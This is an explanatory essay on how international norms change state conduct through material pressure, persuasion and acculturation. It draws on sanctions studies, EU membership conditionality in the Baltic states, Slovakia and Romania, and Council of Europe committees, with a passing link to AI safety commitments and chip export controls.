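# Persuasion, acculturation and coercion: how international norms change the conduct of states, and what would make AI safety obligations stick

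## What state socialization is, and the three pathways

An international norm is a shared standard of what states ought to do. Some norms are written into treaties, like the prohibition in the Genocide Convention of 1948. Others have no binding text, like the expectation that a modern country will have a science policy. State socialization is the process by which a state comes to follow the norms of the international society around it. This is puzzling because no world government enforces most of these norms, yet governments scrap weapons, extend the vote and rewrite constitutions to match them. Most of the theory comes from research on human rights law, the enlargement of the European Union and arms control. The same puzzle now applies to the safety promises of governments and AI companies.

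### Compliance and internalization

Compliance means that a state's conduct matches the rule, whatever the reason. A landlocked country with no ships complies with a whaling ban without doing anything. Specialists distinguish compliance from implementation, which is passing the laws and setting up the offices a treaty calls for, and from effectiveness, which is whether the underlying problem shrinks.

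Internalization goes further than compliance. A state has internalized a norm when the people who run it accept the norm as valid and follow it without outside pressure. Many states instead adopt the norm on paper without changing their practice, a pattern sociologists call decoupling. The standard example is a government that ratifies a treaty against torture and keeps beating prisoners.

Scholars long divided into two camps over why states keep treaties. The enforcement camp held that states break promises when they benefit from doing so, so treaties need inspection and punishment. The management camp, whose best-known members are the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes, held that most breaches come from vague rules and weak administrations, which call for dialogue and technical help. *Why Comply?* describes a similar split in international relations theory between rationalists, who explain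 compliance by coercion and material incentives, and constructivists, who explain it by social learning and norms. Checkel, who wrote the paper, thinks each side explains something important.

### Costs, beliefs and standing

The law professors Goodman and Jinks argued in *How to Influence States* (2004) that there are three ways to change what a state does, and that legal scholars had been working with only two.

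Material pressure changes a state's conduct by increasing the material penalties or rewards for it. Goodman and Jinks called this "coercion" in the 2004 article, but in their book *Socializing States* (2013) they preferred "material inducement". The later name is better because material pressure includes trade deals, which are not much like threats. Officials under material pressure need not reconsider the norm. They want what they wanted before, but a different choice now serves those aims better.

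Persuasion changes beliefs. Officials weigh an argument on its merits, decide that it is right, and change what they want as a result. Checkel (2004), in *Social Mechanisms and the Quality of Cooperation*, associates this pathway with "deep cooperation", which rests on a shift in preferences or identity.

Acculturation is the pathway that Goodman and Jinks added. Officials adopt the beliefs and habits of their state's reference group, the states whose approval and example they care about, without weighing the merits of the norm or the material disadvantages of conforming. The pressure comes from the state's standing in that group and from the discomfort of differing from its members. The officials' preferences about the practice itself may not change, at least at first.

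Suppose a country's army lays landmines along a disputed border, and an ally that pays a fifth of the army's budget threatens to stop paying unless the army removes them. The generals still think the mines are very effective, but they remove them because a fifth of the budget buys more defence than the mines provide. This is material pressure, and the army may well lay mines again if the ally loses interest.

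Now suppose no money is at stake. Foreign military engineers review the records on past mine use with the general staff. They find that most of the people who stepped on the mines were farmers, and that the mines delayed the last attacker by only an afternoon. The generals conclude that the weapon is useless and that laying it is wrong. This is persuasion, and its effect does not depend on the engineers staying.

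In the acculturation version, the country's neighbours have all joined a ban on mines, and its diplomats keep finding themselves in the company of two or three dictatorships whenever the subject comes up. The foreign minister gets tired of this, and the country signs without anyone going through the records or asking whether mines work.

Disapproval can hurt officials under both acculturation and material pressure, so the two are distinguished by why it hurts. If the foreign minister dreads being grouped with dictatorships only because foreign investors will notice and the country will lose money, the case belongs under material pressure. It counts as acculturation when the minister minds the disapproval itself. Goodman and Jinks (2005), in *International Law and State Socialization*, accept that losing standing hurts people and that they try to limit this harm, so an official's wish to avoid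 harm doesn't by itself show which pathway is at work.

Real cases will usually mix all three pathways. The pathways are ideal types, pure models that no actual event matches but that real cases can be compared against. Keeping them apart is useful because, as Goodman and Jinks stress, each leads to different advice about how to design a treaty, and some of the advice conflicts. They do not claim that acculturation is the strongest or most desirable of the three.

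### Other ways of dividing the ground

Two political scientists have proposed similar lists of pathways. Johnston's *Social States*, a study of China in international security institutions from 1980 to 2000, lists persuasion, social influence and mimicking. Social influence works through the desire for status and the fear of shame, and mimicking is copying what others do. Checkel's *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe* (2005) lists strategic calculation, role playing and normative suasion, which is his term for persuasion. In role playing, an official acts the part that a setting expects, without having to agree with it.

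| Goodman and Jinks | Johnston | Checkel | Where the borders differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material pressure | No counterpart | Strategic calculation | Strategic calculation also takes in officials who calculate a gain in status |
| Persuasion | Persuasion | Normative suasion | Close match |
| Acculturation | Social influence; mimicking | Role playing | Johnston separates the wish for status from copying; role playing is mostly about habit and fits the wish for status badly |

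Johnston deliberately leaves a gap in his column, because he wants to explain why states cooperate when cooperation does not serve their material power. Checkel's first row is a bigger problem. If a diplomat calculates that signing will win applause, and wants the applause for its own sake, Goodman and Jinks would call this acculturation, while Checkel would call it strategic calculation. Two researchers could therefore agree on every fact about the diplomat and still report different mechanisms.

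They could also disagree about whether any socialization had happened. Checkel ties the word to the internalization of new roles or interests. Schimmelfennig (2005), in *Strategic Calculation and International Socialization*, treats it as reinforcement, in which a state follows liberal norms for as long as it gains more than it loses by doing so, at home and abroad. By this definition, a government that follows those norms only to get into the European Union is undergoing socialization. An advantage of the broad definition, on which socialization means coming to follow the norms by any route, is that it leaves open whether the state has internalized them.

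### Can anyone socialize a state?

The obvious objection is that a state is not a person, so it has no beliefs to change and cannot feel embarrassed. Alvarez (2005) raised this objection to Goodman and Jinks in *Do States Socialize?*, arguing that it is people who socialize, not states, and that a theory of socialization that mentions hardly any people is "oddly depopulated".

Alvarez, who teaches international law, builds his case on the legal scholar Brian Simpson's archival history of how Britain dealt with the Genocide Convention. Britain had just fought a war against a genocidal regime and did not want to keep the option of committing genocide. Even so, it came close to voting against the convention in 1948 and did not ratify it until April 1970. Simpson traces the delay to particular offices and individuals. The Home Office feared that foreign governments would request the extradition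 of people they were pursuing out of political spite. Government lawyers worried that the text might cover attacks on culture, or acts that Britain had committed in its colonies. The Foreign Office cared more about how Britain looked abroad, but its own legal adviser, Gerald Fitzmaurice, ruled out the easy compromise of ratifying with a reservation. By 1955 a Foreign Office official was complaining of "solid obstruction of the kind that only the Home Office can produce". Ratification took a stubborn member of Parliament and, eventually, a new Labour government.

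Alvarez argues that Britain did none of this as a single actor. If bureaucratic habit, personal leadership and legal doctrine determine what happens in such cases, a theory of compliance should account for them.

Goodman and Jinks concede that nobody coerces, persuades or acculturates a state as such. What a state does reflects the socialization of particular individuals, who may be government representatives, members of interest groups or a domestic public. The remaining question is which individuals are socialized, in what ways and under what conditions. Goodman and Jinks still favor studying states in aggregate, with good reason. In-depth histories of constitution-making in a hundred countries would find a hundred different combinations of personalities and institutions, but no single history would show that the constitutions themselves have grown strikingly alike.

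This concession makes "the state wanted to fit in" shorthand for a claim about actual people, and a researcher who makes that claim still has to say who they were.

Alvarez also doubts that officials ever conform without thinking. He suspects that they weigh specific costs and benefits for anything beyond routine decisions, and that the British officials would not have recognized themselves as mimics. Goodman and Jinks answer that people can think and still be acculturated, because acculturation is distinguished by what they consider and what they leave out. They cite a December 1948 telegram in which the attorney general, Sir Hartley Shawcross, based his argument on which countries Britain would be grouped with. He warned the foreign secretary that failing to vote for the convention would put Britain "in a minority consisting of the Slav States and South Africa".

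In the same sentence, however, Shawcross also called the criticism that would follow "justified", which is a brief judgement on the merits. A joint memorandum of the two ministries in 1952 warned that staying out would hand useful propaganda to the Communists, which could count as a strategic harm in the Cold War. So the files make it hard to explain the British vote without acculturation or by acculturation alone. They also bear on a narrower question than they seem to, because officials in London already accepted that genocide was a crime and were arguing over whether to sign a particular text.

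Alvarez also asks what comfort the theory offers policymakers now if socialization took two decades in a law-abiding democracy. Goodman and Jinks reply that some norms, such as women's suffrage and decolonization, have spread quickly, and that another twenty to forty years might be a reasonable wait for a durable global culture of human rights. A wait that long would be less reasonable in an arms race.

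The other difficulty, probably the more serious of the two, is that acculturation alone may not be enough for every kind of problem. Alvarez finds it most plausible in coordination games, such as driving on one side of the road, where everyone gains from doing the same thing and nobody gains from deviating. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by cheating while the others comply, and he suggests that keeping people to the rule may require persuasion or material pressure. The 2005 reply does not address this difficulty.

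### Is acculturation a halfway house?

Harold Hongju Koh, a law dean who wrote his own influential account of why nations obey international law, accepted most of the typology but doubted that acculturation was a separate category. He called it "really an intermediate way between coercion and persuasion". On this view, an acculturated state has partly accepted the norm. It no longer obeys grudgingly but is not fully convinced, and conviction should remain the goal.

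Goodman and Jinks reply that Koh has mistaken a process for a result. Acculturation is a process of influence, however deep the resulting change. Someone who takes on a belief because everyone around them holds it can come to hold it without reservation, and most people acquired their table manners this way. The original article is partly to blame for the confusion because it relied on cases of public conformity without private acceptance. It used those cases as evidence of which pathway was at work. All three pathways change behaviour, so a change in behaviour alone cannot distinguish between them, but conformity without conviction at least counts against persuasion.

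Goodman and Jinks describe several ways shallow conformity could deepen. A government that ratifies a treaty for show gives local campaigners a text to cite and a standing they lacked, whether or not it meant to. Officials who praise a norm in public lead audiences to expect them to live up to it, and may come to believe their own speeches because saying what they don't believe is uncomfortable. The political theorist Jon Elster calls this the "civilizing force of hypocrisy". The first few insincere ratifications also earn applause, but once other states notice that ratifying is easy, the next government has to pass legislation to get the same credit.

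The evidence they offered in 2005 was thin. They relied on a statistical study by Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui, while acknowledging reservations about how it measured abuses. According to the study, even empty promises contribute to a worldwide movement that eventually improves practice. In a later article, *Incomplete Internalization and Compliance with Human Rights Law*, they maintained that acculturation generally does not block deeper reform and often helps it.

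More direct support comes from *Pathways to Socialisation*, which follows China into United Nations peacekeeping and Russia into international development aid. It attributes both changes to rivalry with the Western powers for status. On its account, each government first rejected the dominant norms, then passively accepted them, and finally learned and internalized them, without feeling that it belonged to the group that had set them. This is awkward for Koh, because rivalry for status apparently led to the deep acceptance that he reserves for persuasion. But two cases show only that states can internalize norms this way. How often they get that far is, as Goodman and Jinks say themselves, an empirical question that no definition of acculturation can settle.

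## Material pressure: how sanctions and conditional rewards change conduct

Material pressure is the easiest of the three pathways to write down as a rule because it changes only the incentives for a policy, as it did for the generals and their landmines. Researchers have tried hard to count how often it works, but they disagree.

### When a government gives in

A government complies when

*pS* + *qd*ᵗ*R* > *C*

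Here *S* is the harm a threatened penalty would do, and *p* is how much complying lowers the chance of suffering it. *R* is the value of a promised reward, and *q* is how much complying raises the chance of getting it. Rewards usually come late. A reward keeps a fraction *d* of its value for each year of waiting, and *t* is the number of years. *C* is what the government would lose at home by complying, in votes, allies, income or control.

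The officials who decide whether to comply make these estimates, and they count the effects that matter to them. An embargo that empties the shops but leaves the presidential guard well fed has a small *S*. Both *p* and *q* are differences, so if officials expect the embargo to continue whatever they do, *p* is zero and the embargo gives them no reason to comply, however much it hurts.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to let a minority use its own language in court. A nationalist coalition partner objects, and losing its goodwill would do the government 40 points of harm on some arbitrary scale. Neighbouring countries threaten trade restrictions that would do 50 points of harm. Officials think the law would cut the chance of restrictions by 40 percentage points, and that reduction is worth 20 points. A club of rich countries offers membership worth 100 points in five years' time.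 The law would raise the chance of admission by 60 percentage points, and officials discount rewards by a tenth for each year of delay, so the offer is worth about 35 points today. The benefits total 55 points, which is more than the 40 points of harm from losing the partner's goodwill, so the government passes the law.

Small changes can alter the government's answer. If it hears that several members plan to block the country anyway, and passing the law now adds only 30 percentage points to the chances of admission, the offer is worth 18, the total falls to 38, and the government refuses. It also refuses if the promise is as firm as before but admission is twelve years away, because the total is then 37. If the coalition partner would bring down the government over the law, raising the domestic cost to 60, the original threat and offer together are too small.

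### The enforcement deficit

The value of *p* depends on whether anybody will carry out the threat, and carrying it out also hurts the punisher. Suppose ten countries would each gain 2 points if a neighbour stopped some abuse, and any one of them could stop it by imposing an embargo, at a loss of 5 points to itself. Together the ten countries would gain 20 points and lose 5, but no country will give up 5 points to gain 2, so each waits for another to act. The result is an enforcement deficit, in which governments punish violations less than they would all like. A target that understands this will not take threats very seriously. The deficit is particularly bad for human rights, because a government that tortures its own citizens usually does no material harm to its trading partners.

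The survey *International Economic Sanctions* treats the League of Nations' sanctions against Italy, which invaded Ethiopia in 1935, as the pattern that later failures followed. The League's members struggled to stay coordinated and to withstand the political consequences at home, while Italy found other ways to trade.

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) describes similar hesitation by the United States. A 1996 law threatened foreign companies that invested in Iranian oil and gas, but Washington then waived the penalties for European firms. In 1988 the Reagan administration wanted to force Manuel Noriega out of power in Panama without permanently damaging the Panamanian economy. It imposed sanctions gradually and weakened them with exemptions. Noriega stayed in power until American troops removed him. Other governments can also undermine sanctions by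 helping the target. Sanctions lasted more than 13 years on average when another major power did so, against under six when nobody did.

A club deciding whether to admit a new member is in a better position, because its members can keep an applicant out by doing nothing, without giving up any existing trade. Admission to the European Union also requires a unanimous vote of the member governments, so one determined member can hold up an applicant that the others would admit.

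### What European membership could buy

In the 1990s Latvia, Estonia, Slovakia and Romania had to decide how to treat large ethnic minorities. Latvia's independence left about 700,000 people stateless, most of them Russian speakers, and as many as 400,000 people in Estonia had no citizenship. Ethnic Hungarians made up nearly 10 percent of Slovakia's population and about 8 percent of Romania's. The European Union (EU), the Council of Europe and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) pressed the four governments to pass more generous laws. All three organizations argued, advised and criticized. The EU, and sometimes the Council of Europe, also made membership depend on particular changes to the law, a practice known as conditionality.

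In *International Actors on the Domestic Scene*, Kelley (2004) used this unevenness as a natural experiment. She divided the four countries' record from 1991 to 1999 into 64 cases, each covering one issue under one government, and interviewed 76 people who knew the negotiations. She graded each outcome by how well it matched international standards. Kelley uses "socialization" only for argument, praise and shaming with no concrete reward attached.

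| What the organizations did | Cases | Compatible | Partly compatible | Not compatible | Estimated chance of a compatible law under strong domestic opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 0% |
| Socialization only | 25 | 2 | 5 | 18 | 3% |
| Socialization plus conditional membership | 19 | 14 | 2 | 3 | 57% |

The last column comes from an ordered logit, a regression for ranked outcomes. Both kinds of effort helped in that model, but conditionality had a larger effect, with stronger statistical support (a coefficient of 3.65, against 2.42 for socialization). Against weak opposition, socialization alone had an estimated 74 percent chance of producing a compatible law, although Kelley warns that this figure rests on five or fewer cases. In the raw counts for strong opposition, socialization alone produced no compatible laws and three partly compatible ones in 15 attempts,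 while conditionality produced seven compatible laws in 12.

There were good reasons to expect conditionality to fail too. Complying hurt governments politically right away, while membership was years away and uncertain. The EU's demands were often vague and came alongside hundreds of others on subjects from electricity to trade. The best explanation for conditionality's success is probably the size of *R*. These governments wanted membership so much that even a heavily discounted chance of it outweighed a fight at home.

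Latvia's citizenship law is a good example. In June 1994 the Latvian parliament passed a law with a strict naturalization quota, under a proposal that would have naturalized about 2,000 people a year. At that rate, Latvia would have needed 350 years to naturalize all its stateless residents. The Council of Europe made clear it would not admit Latvia with such a law. The prime minister asked the president to send the law back, citing the Council's requirements, and by late July parliament had dropped the quota.

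Estonia took longer. The OSCE had been urging it since 1992 to let stateless children become citizens, and in April 1997 the prime minister was still refusing. The EU took up the request that July. In December, a few days before EU leaders met to choose which countries to invite to negotiations, the Estonian government agreed to discuss an amendment. Parliament voted the amendment down twice, then passed it in December 1998, a month after the EU complained again.

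The Council of Europe admitted Romania in 1993 after Romania committed to passing a law on national minorities. Romania never passed one, despite two years of OSCE lobbying and repeated criticism from the Council. Kelley presents this as a failure of socialization, but it also illustrates the decision rule, because *q* was zero once Romania had received its reward of membership.

The organizations always argued their case when they used conditionality, so comparing cases cannot show what conditionality would have done alone. Kelley therefore used counterfactual analysis, asking whether each success would have happened without the softer efforts. In 1996 Slovakia's governing coalition pushed through penal code amendments that would have let the state imprison people for organizing "subversive" rallies. The president returned the bill, and it eventually failed because a few coalition members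 defected while the EU was preparing its assessment of the candidates. They had supported the bill months before, and hardly anyone had tried to persuade them since. The coalition had also softened the text, which should have made it easier to vote for. The coming assessment seems to be the only plausible reason they defected.

The politicians' own explanations fit this reading, since they rarely defended the concessions as morally right. When the Slovak prime minister Mikuláš Dzurinda came under attack over a minority language law, he protested that "it was not me" who had put the requirement into the constitution. Kelley concludes that conditionality motivated governments to act, but she credits socialization with guiding the content of the new laws. For example, European advisers helped devise the system that replaced Latvia's quota.

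Kelley's statistics call for some caution because she coded the opposition, the outside pressure and the outcome from her own case studies, and some of the 64 cases are the same dispute under successive governments. Years of argument might also have contributed to changes that were then credited to conditionality. Kelley answers that in several cases years of argument changed nothing until membership was at stake, but that would also be true if the arguments had been slowly accumulating. The timing is stronger evidence for conditionality, because slow persuasion would not be expected to produce changes so regularly in the weeks around an EU report or summit.

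Kelley says that she measured behaviour, not belief. If an OSCE envoy convinced a third of a parliament and the other two thirds outvoted them, she would count that as a failure. She also put persuasion and social influence in one category, so her results cannot show whether argument or the wish to fit in had less effect. None of the governments reversed its concessions during the study, but they were still waiting to join the EU, and Kelley does not treat the lack of reversals as evidence of internalization. Their conduct after admission is a better test of whether they had internalized the norms.

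Schimmelfennig finds that the prospect of joining the EU and NATO was necessary for lasting compliance in countries that had started out violating liberal norms, but that its effect depended on who governed. It worked where the major parties were all liberal or where liberal and antiliberal parties competed, and it failed under antiliberal regimes. The domestic cost *C* reconciles this with Kelley's finding that policymakers' willingness to compromise depended less on their initial views than on how much they wanted the reward. A nationalist can concede a clause in a language law and stay in office, but a ruler who governs by harassing opponents and bending election rules risks losing office if he complies. Slovakia under Vladimír Mečiar fits this fairly well. His coalition dropped the penal code amendments, but Mečiar would not compromise on the election laws. He also refused to restore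 bilingual school certificates, though doing so would have threatened his hold on power much less.

### How often sanctions work

Few governments can offer anything as valuable as EU membership. Their usual tool is economic sanctions, which cut trade, aid or finance to force a political concession. Hufbauer and colleagues examined 174 sanctions episodes, starting with the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War and ending in 2000. Because some episodes had several targets or goals, they counted 204 observations and judged 70 of them (34 percent) at least partly successful. The success rate was 51 percent for modest goals, such as freeing a political prisoner, and about 30 percent for regime change or other major changes of policy.

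These successes can include episodes in which the sender only partly achieved its goal and sanctions made a modest contribution. The authors scored each episode from 1 to 4 on how far the sender got what it wanted and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two scores. They counted a product of 9 or more as a success.

In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) re-examined an earlier edition of the same study, which had reported 40 successes in 115 cases. He accepted five, which lowers the success rate from about a third to about 4 percent. In his view, direct or indirect force had settled 18 of the others, eight showed no evidence that the target had made the concession, six were not economic sanctions, and three were impossible to judge. Kimberly Ann Elliott, who coauthored the original study, debated him in *International Security*, in an exchange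 that included *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

Much of the disagreement is about how much credit sanctions deserve for an outcome. If sanctions received full credit for all 18 cases that Pape attributes to force, his success rate would rise to 20 percent. Hufbauer and colleagues ask whether sanctions contributed to an outcome, often alongside diplomacy and troops, while Pape asks whether sanctions can succeed alone. His question is the right one for a government that hopes to avoid using force, and Hufbauer and colleagues themselves advise leaders not to count on sanctions alone.

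Pape also defines sanctions more narrowly. He excludes trade disputes, as well as economic warfare, which aims to weaken an opponent's military capacity rather than extract a concession. Export controls on advanced AI chips resemble economic warfare more than sanctions in his sense, so we can infer little about them from any of these rates.

Newer data give a similar success rate. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation (2022) puts it at about 30 percent, citing work by Felbermayr and colleagues. This doesn't answer Pape's objection to what the earlier study counted as a success, which would presumably apply to any new database too. Djankov and Su (2024), in *The Effects of Economic Sanctions*, looked at the past 30 years and found sanctions effective only when their goal was well measured. Sabatini and Isard (2025) likewise recommend that the sender choose a limited goal, announce it at the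 start and coordinate it with its allies.

Clear goals matter because a government that can't tell which concession would end the sanctions has little reason to make one. In *How Not to Sanction*, Drezner (2022) examined two famous failures, the United Nations sanctions on Iraq between the Gulf wars and the American sanctions on Iran from 2018. He found that both caused crippling economic costs but produced no observable concessions, and he lists the failure to make clear demands as an underappreciated obstacle.

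Pape offers other reasons why economic pain so often fails to change a state's conduct. Nationalism makes people willing to suffer a lot before they give in to foreigners, which raises *C*. Modern administrations find substitutes for the missing goods, and unpopular rulers push the remaining hardship onto their opponents, both of which lower *S*. Still, sanctions that do more economic damage seem more likely to work. In Hufbauer and colleagues' data, successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3 percent of its national income and failed ones 1.6 percent, excluding Iraq, an extreme case. Sanctions also worked in 46 percent of cases between countries on cordial terms, compared with 19 percent between antagonists. Friendly countries have more trade and aid to lose, and find it less humiliating to concede to each other.

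### Threats that nobody has to carry out

All these rates may be too low, because successful threats are hard to count. Drezner (2003) points out in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* that a target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions should concede before they start. Most successful coercion should therefore end at the threat, and senders will mostly impose sanctions on targets that have already decided to hold out.

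Suppose senders threaten 100 governments with sanctions. Fifty give in at once. The senders impose sanctions on the other fifty, and ten of those eventually give in. In total, 60 percent of the governments gave in, but a researcher who studies only imposed sanctions will report a success rate of 20 percent, or ten out of fifty.

Nooruddin (2002) tested for this kind of bias with a statistical model that jointly estimates whether a sender imposes sanctions and whether they succeed. He found that the unmeasured factors that make sanctions more likely also make them less likely to work, as one would expect if the easy targets had already conceded. According to *Using the Carrot as the Stick*, research on a database that includes threats has found that targets are more likely to give in at the threat stage when the sanctions are credible and costly.

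The size of the correction is hard to estimate. Hufbauer and colleagues did include some episodes that never got past a threat, such as the American warning to Ecuador after its coup in 2000. Diplomats make other threats in private, and some fail. When a sender bluffs, is ignored and drops the matter, that failure is also missing from a list of imposed sanctions, and counting such bluffs would bring the success rate back down.

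### Trade agreements with human rights clauses

Trade agreements lie between sanctions and EU membership. Many now mention human rights, but only some let the parties withdraw benefits from a government that violates them. Hafner-Burton (2005), in *Trading Human Rights*, calls the enforceable clauses "hard" and the others "soft". The Cotonou Agreement between the European Community and a group of African, Caribbean and Pacific states has a hard clause. The Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa has a soft one in its treaty, and its members took no formal notice of state terror in Zimbabwe.

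Hafner-Burton compared up to 177 states between 1972 and 2002, rating repression on a five-level scale that covered killings, torture and political imprisonment. She controlled for democracy, wealth, trade and each state's previous level of repression. States in agreements with hard clauses were more likely to improve the following year. For a government at the second-worst level, membership raised the chance of improvement by about six percentage points. Ratifying the main human rights treaties made no detectable difference.

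Her claim that hard clauses work and soft ones don't is less well supported than it looks. In the main model, the estimated effect of soft clauses was slightly larger (−0.265, against −0.255 for hard ones), but it was too imprecise to rule out zero. On two other measures of repression, hard clauses had the larger estimated effect, but the difference was within the margin of error. Her results support the view that hard clauses go with less repression, but they don't show that enforcement is the reason.

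The case histories are better evidence of material pressure at work. In 1995 the European Parliament asked for an investigation of child labour in Pakistan, and the European Commission considered banning imports. Pakistan responded with a law against child labour, and the Commission never imposed the ban. After Rwanda's army violently cleared a refugee camp, the European Community withheld reconstruction money until the government agreed to prosecute those responsible.

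Enforcement is weak here too. France kept sending aid to Rwanda while the European Community's sanctions were in force, and Hafner-Burton argues that such clauses failed with China and Russia because political resolve was lacking. The United States admitted Côte d'Ivoire to a trade programme in exchange for small advances in workers' rights, although serious violations of civil and political rights continued. Nearly nine in ten of the states with hard agreements also had trade agreements with the EU, which is an unusually large market to lose.

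Spilker and Böhmelt (2013), in *The impact of preferential trade agreements on governmental repression revisited*, object that governments know what they are signing. If those that intend to keep repressing avoid enforceable clauses, the clauses will seem to improve conduct even if they change nothing. Hafner-Burton had anticipated part of this objection, and reported that repressive governments were about as likely as others to join agreements with hard clauses. That doesn't fully answer it, because two governments can be equally repressive when invited to join, but the one that already plans to stop has much less to fear from signing.

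## Persuasion: how it works and the conditions it needs

A government may plan to stop torturing people because someone has convinced its officials that torture is wrong. Persuasion is the hardest pathway to observe because the decisive change happens in the officials' minds.

### From a message to a policy

Persuasion changes a state's conduct in four steps. An official has to pay attention to a message, then weigh its reasons against what they already believe and change a belief. The official then has to persuade the government to adopt a new policy, and other officials have to put it into practice. If each step succeeds half the time, only one message in sixteen changes what the state does.

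Goodman and Jinks describe two techniques for the early steps. Framing means presenting a norm so that it connects with something the audience already accepts. Cueing means prompting people, often with new information, to think harder about a view they have held without much thought. The engineers in the landmine example use framing if they describe the use of mines as an attack on civilians, which the generals already consider dishonourable. They use cueing if they show the generals the casualty records and ask what the mines achieved. Cueing is somewhat risky, because generals who think harder may find better reasons for keeping their mines.

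Bargaining and changes in tactics can look like persuasion from outside. In bargaining, the parties trade promises and threats while their preferences stay fixed. A minister who accepts a mine ban in return for fishing rights has not changed any belief about mines. New information can also change tactics without changing goals, as when a general learns that the enemy has bought mine-clearing vehicles and orders more artillery. Checkel calls this simple learning. In complex learning, contact with other people changes what an official wants.

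A skilled chair can also change an outcome without changing anybody's mind. Suppose three delegates must choose between a ban, a limit and no rule.

| Delegate | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ban | Limit | No rule |
| B | Limit | No rule | Ban |
| C | No rule | Ban | Limit |

Suppose that one majority prefers a ban to a limit, another prefers the limit to no rule, and a third prefers no rule to the ban. The chair can then decide the outcome by choosing the order of the votes. To get the ban, the chair first holds a vote between the limit and no rule. The limit wins, then loses to the ban. To get no rule, the chair starts with the ban against the limit. The ban wins, then loses to no rule. The political scientist William Riker called this kind of manipulation "heresthetics". Checkel's *Persuasion in International Institutions* (2002) classes it as "thin"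 persuasion and reserves "thick" persuasion for argument that changes attitudes.

### Does the better argument win?

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas used the term "communicative action" for exchanges in which people try to reach a shared understanding and are willing to lose the argument. Participants can challenge any statement on its truth, the rightness of the norm behind it, or the speaker's sincerity. Suppose a diplomat says that foreign inspectors must visit a laboratory because an accident there would endanger everyone. The host can answer that an accident would not endanger everyone, that no state should have to admit inspectors, or that the diplomat really wants to steal research. Argument can make progress on truth and rightness, but sincerity is mostly a matter of trust.

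Habermas also describes an "ideal speech situation", in which only the quality of the arguments counts, not the speaker's rank. He claims that people who argue seriously have to proceed as though their debate could be like this, not that real debates are.

Thomas Risse brought these ideas into the study of international relations in *Let's Argue!*, a 2000 essay that he reprinted in *Domestic Politics and Norm Diffusion in International Relations* (2017). He later said that the essay only opened a German debate to English-speaking readers. Two obvious objections are that states have no common culture to argue within and that power is never absent between them. Risse replies that negotiators can build a common background, as East–West negotiators did during the Cold War by regularly exchanging memories of the Second World War, and that power can be present without deciding the outcome. He suggests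 several signs that people are really arguing: speakers don't appeal to their rank, they say the same things to different audiences, weak parties sometimes win, and powerful ones change their minds against their apparent interests.

Risse's main example is German unification. The Soviet leadership had wanted a united Germany to be neutral. In February 1990 the American secretary of state, James Baker, argued that a Germany inside NATO would be less dangerous to Moscow than an independent one, and Mikhail Gorbachev was noncommittal. At a summit at the end of May, President Bush argued instead that principles of European security that Gorbachev believed in gave Germany the right to choose its own alliance. Gorbachev agreed immediately, and his advisers were so stunned that some began quarrelling in front of the Americans. Bush's argument was framing in Goodman and Jinks's sense. Bush was arguing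 without being open to persuasion himself, which Risse calls "rhetorical action", so it was apparently enough that Gorbachev was open to it.

The Soviet economy was in deep crisis, and German credits were part of the final settlement. Risse points out that Moscow had alternatives, such as leaving its 300,000 troops in East Germany, but that shows only that Gorbachev could have refused. A leader who expects to lose may welcome a principle that lets him concede gracefully. The advisers' astonishment is better evidence for Risse, since a planned concession would presumably not have surprised them. However, the account of their astonishment comes from a history by Philip Zelikow and Condoleezza Rice, who had both worked for Bush.

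Checkel doubts that a good argument is enough to persuade people. He says fieldworkers often find that minds change because the speaker is persuasive and the listener is open-minded. Even the most logical or moral argument may achieve little if a weak debater makes it or the listener firmly believes otherwise. He also complains that Habermas offers no way to test his theory, because it relies on persuasion without explaining how persuasion works. Checkel therefore turned to social psychology, although he admits that many scholars consider its laboratory findings a confusing mass of conflicting hypotheses.

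### Conditions that make officials easier to persuade

Checkel took most of the following conditions from that literature and added group size after studying committees at work.

| Condition | Why it should help |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty, because an issue is new or a policy has failed | Officials have a reason to seek out new information and think about it |
| Novice officials | They have few settled beliefs for the message to contradict |
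| A respected persuader from a group the official belongs to, or wants to join | Officials trust the speaker's knowledge and motives |
| Argument instead of lecturing | Officials can examine the reasons without seeming to take orders |
| A small group | Members have time to question and answer one another |
| Low politicization | Outside events have not yet hardened positions |
| Privacy | Officials can think aloud and back down without embarrassment |

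The first two conditions would also make officials more likely to change their minds if they were simply updating their estimates from evidence. Suppose a report is three times as likely to appear if dual citizenship helps immigrants integrate than if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, a novice who thought the odds were even should now be 75 percent confident that it helps, while a veteran who gave the idea a 5 percent chance should rise only to about 14 percent. Both can update this way without talking to anyone. Checkel accepts this and says his contribution is the conditions about who is talking and how.

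One problem with those conditions is that a respected insider could help acculturation as much as persuasion. An official who accepts a view because an admired member of a desirable club holds it may be conforming to a reference group without having weighed the view's merits. To tell the two apart, we would need to know whether the official can give reasons for the new view, and whether a better argument from someone less admired would also have worked.

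### Two committees in Strasbourg

In the early 1990s the Council of Europe set up two committees of experts, one on nationality and one on national minorities. Checkel interviewed members in five rounds over five years and read confidential summaries of nearly all the meetings. He asked members how their own thinking had changed, then asked them to rank coercion, bargaining, imitation and persuasion as descriptions of what had happened overall. He also asked whether their ranking had changed over time.

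The minorities committee bargained throughout its five years. The war in Bosnia had made its subject politically charged, and members traded concessions from fixed positions. Nationality law was a duller subject. Checkel's *Building New Identities?* (2000) describes how the nationality committee revised a 1963 treaty that treated dual nationality as something to prevent. That policy was plainly failing, since the number of dual nationals was rising anyway. The full committee had 25 to 35 people and met 17 times, but a working party of no more than ten did most of the real debating. Most members were lawyers with long experience of the subject. Three interviewees, without prompting, named the same Austrian, Swiss and Italian members as the people who had changed minds.

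At least two members seem to have fundamentally rethought their views on nationality. Another, who also sat in the working party, attended some 34 days of meetings over nearly four years without changing his or her beliefs. The newcomers from eastern Europe, who should have been the easiest to persuade, mostly listened and copied. Checkel expects them eventually to believe in what they copied, but he had not yet interviewed any of them. Once the text neared completion in late 1995, the talks became political and the members started to bargain. The 1997 treaty dropped the general prohibition on dual nationality and let each state decide whether to allow it.

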